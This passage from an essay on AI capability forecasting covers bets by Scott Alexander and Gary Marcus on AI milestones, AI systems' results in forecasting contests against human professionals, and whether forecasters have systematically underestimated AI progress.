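**Scott Alexander's bet on image generation** covered five odd scenes, such as a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander would win $100 from Vitor if, by June 1, 2025, an image generator got three of the five scenes right in every detail, with ten tries at each. He claimed victory within months, in September 2022, but withdrew the claim after readers objected to his grading. He won in 2025.

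These terms were lenient. A generator that gets a picture right only 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and so about a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five scenes. Alexander won fairly, but he could have won with an unreliable generator, so Marcus could still be right that nobody had solved the underlying problem.

**Marcus's 2022 list** is much stricter. He offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would not manage three of five tasks by 2029:

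- watch a film and accurately explain what is going on, including the characters' motives
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language
- turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Musk did not take the bet, but the list still works as a public prediction. Words like "reliably" and "arbitrary" make its standard closer to pass^k than to pass@k, so one impressive success does not settle an item. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean shows that AI can write checkable mathematics at a very large scale, so AI looks likely to meet the last item well before 2029. The cooking item looks safest for Marcus, since robots that can do a task still mostly do it in limited settings.

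**Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage**, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, runs to the end of 2027. It keeps four of those five tasks, dropping the cook, and adds six:

- write short biographies without obvious fabrications
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays worthy of an Oscar
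- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize

Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten. He agreed to give $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus agreed to give $2,000 if Brundage wins. As an ordinary wager, this would make sense for Brundage only if he were at least 91% sure of winning.

In September 2026 Marcus said he knew of none of the ten tasks that AI had achieved. That seems harsh for the video game task, given how well GPT-6 Astra had just done on ARC-AGI-3, although the games in that test are much simpler than most commercial ones. Two months later, the Riemann proof gave Brundage a reasonable candidate for the discovery task. But he needs eight of the ten to win. If the judges reject the book and the screenplay, which depend on taste, AI has to manage all the others. Even if AI had a 90% chance on each of those eight, Brundage would have only a 43% chance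 of winning (0.9⁸) if the outcomes were independent, so he needs success on the tasks to be correlated.

### AI systems as forecasters

Until recently, forecasting was itself a gap in AI capabilities. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he reports that this has changed. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test.

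Metaculus also runs contests between teams of AI systems and professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the AI team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
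| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last difference is far too small to show that people are still ahead, though four of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system. The questions changed each season, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Even so, someone who extended the trend in the summer of 2025 would have predicted that the AI systems' deficit would grow, just before it nearly disappeared.

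### Do the errors run in one direction?

Most of the large errors above were underestimates, but that is partly because of which forecasts we can score so far. If a forecast says AI will first do something in 2054, we'll know the date was too late as soon as AI does it, but we can't know it was too early until 2054 has passed. So the forecasts of distant dates that we can score today are mostly ones where AI came earlier than predicted.

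Questions about a fixed date don't have this problem, but forecasters still tend to underestimate progress on them. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk* scored predictions from a forecasting tournament on 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both groups underestimated AI progress. They also overestimated progress in climate technology, so general pessimism about technology was not the cause.

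The errors on FrontierMath, the Millennium problem and the surveys of mathematicians' work were not independent. All three depended on the same advance in mathematical reasoning, so anyone who failed to foresee it was bound to be wrong on all of them. Counting each as a separate failure makes the record look more one-sided than it is, just as treating linked gaps as independent distorts a forecast.

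The kind of task seems to matter too. Forecasters most clearly underestimated progress in mathematics, computer security and competitive programming, where a program can check the answer. They predicted laundry folding and Claude's Pokémon victory too early, and both tasks require a system to perceive its surroundings and act over many steps. Revenue doesn't fit this pattern, because it reflects what people will pay for AI rather than performance on a benchmark, and forecasters still underestimated it by almost half.

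Moving every date closer to correct for past errors would therefore be a mistake when forecasting clock reading or learning on the job. The forecasts for laundry and Pokémon were already too early, and this rule would have made them worse.
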